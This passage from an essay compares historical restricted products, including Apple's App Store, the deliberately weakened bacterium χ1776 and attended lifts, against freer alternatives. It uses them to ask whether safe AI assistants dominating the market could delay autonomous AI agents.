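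Apple's success did not starve the freer alternatives either. Google's Android system lets people install apps from outside its official store, and it runs on most of the world's smartphones. Google gave Android to phone makers for free because it earns money from the advertisements people see when they search on their phones. Companies also kept buying personal computers that run any program. Since 2024, a law in Europe has required Apple to loosen its restriction by allowing other app stores on the iPhone.

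### A bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory

Biologists made a restricted product in the 1970s. They had learned to put genes from other organisms into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and some worried that bacteria carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the danger. They recommended that researchers do the riskier experiments in bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

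The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, adopted this idea in its 1976 rules. For some experiments, it required a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could survive or pass on the added DNA in natural conditions. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham built the first strain to qualify, χ1776, named after the bicentenary of American independence.

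They disabled it in several ways:

- It could not make diaminopimelic acid, which it needed to build its cell wall. The human gut contains very little of this substance, and without it a growing cell bursts.
- It could not make thymine, one of the four building blocks of DNA. A cell deprived of thymine dies, and its DNA starts to break down.
- Bile, which is present in the gut, killed it.
- It could not repair the damage that ultraviolet light does to DNA, so sunlight was dangerous to it.

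Combining defects was meant to make survival extremely unlikely. If one cell in 10,000 could overcome each of two independent defects, only one in 100 million would overcome both. But bacteria can survive in ways the designer did not anticipate. Some cells in an early version survived without diaminopimelic acid by producing a slimy coat, so Curtiss had to add a mutation that prevented them from making the coat. The work took more than a year, much longer than he had expected.

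The weaknesses that made the bacterium χ1776 die easily in the gut also made it hard to keep alive in the lab. Traces of detergent left on glassware could kill it. It grew slowly and needed extra nutrients, and any hardier microbe that got into the culture soon outgrew it. Researchers still did important work with it. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used it to copy the rat gene for insulin, and a year later a team at Harvard made it produce the rat protein that insulin is formed from.

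Once they had a choice, most researchers went back from χ1776 to strains that were easier to grow. Experiments in the late 1970s suggested that even K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, had great difficulty living in the human gut. The DNA of a mouse virus, when put into bacteria, was also far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules at the start of 1979 and again in 1980, after which most work with K-12 no longer required a specially weakened strain or an elaborate laboratory.

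χ1776 never took over the field, though nobody seems to have counted the laboratories that used it. The 1976 rules allowed ordinary K-12 for less risky experiments, so laboratories kept stocks of it and continued to improve it. The same NIH grants paid for work with both strains. The restriction on riskier experiments lasted three or four years, and it lasted that long only because the NIH, which funded the research, required it.

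Researchers kept a milder restriction, the E. coli strain K-12, which had lived in laboratories since 1922 and had lost much of its ability to live in people. Most still do their routine gene copying in its descendants, and they give up nothing for this safety because K-12 is also convenient. χ1776 was safer, but using it took extra work every day.

### Who paid, and how much time the restriction bought

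The table compares how long each restricted product held its position with how long it probably delayed the freer technology. The delays are rough judgements, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restricted product.

| Restricted product | Peak share | What paid for the freer technology | How long it held | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | About 40% of new vehicles for Mobileye alone | Advertising profits, investors and sales of assistance | Since 2007, and still ahead in private cars | Little at Waymo, longer at some car makers |
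| Attended lifts | Nearly all lifts in large American buildings | Sales to small buildings and sales of attended lifts | About 60 years | A few years in the 1950s |
| Minitel | About 40% of people in France | Foreign governments, then investors | About 15 years | Up to two years, in France only |
| AOL | About half of American homes online | Governments, investors and AOL itself | Until the mid-1990s as a closed service | Hardly any |
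| iPhone with App Store | Over half of American smartphones | Google's advertising and sales of personal computers | Since 2008 | None that is easy to see |
| χ1776 | Never a majority | The same research grants | Three to four years | Brief, and only for riskier experiments |

A product can dominate for a long time without delaying its rivals much. Attended lifts lasted longest, but for most of those 60 years automatic lifts were not good enough for busy buildings. Without attended lifts, engineers would still have had to invent better doors and controls, and would have had less money to do it. Similarly, if assistants outsell autonomous agents for the next five years because the agents are unreliable, the assistants' sales will look like a success for the market-dominance route even if they haven't delayed the agents at all.

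The freer technologies also avoided the conditions that ended breeder reactors and supersonic airliners. A small apartment building could buy one automatic lift, and a student could put up a website for almost nothing. Waymo, the exception, needed billions of dollars before it could carry passengers, and it survived because Alphabet could wait for a return. AI agents have both advantages, because small customers can build them cheaply on an existing model and several of their developers have parent companies as rich as Alphabet.

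Restricted products slowed a competitor most clearly where one organisation controlled both the funding and the choice of product. General Motors could end Cruise's robotaxis because it paid for them, and NIH could make its grant holders use χ1776. Neither had that power over anyone with other funding. The seller of a popular AI assistant would have even less control, because it wouldn't be paying for its competitors' research.
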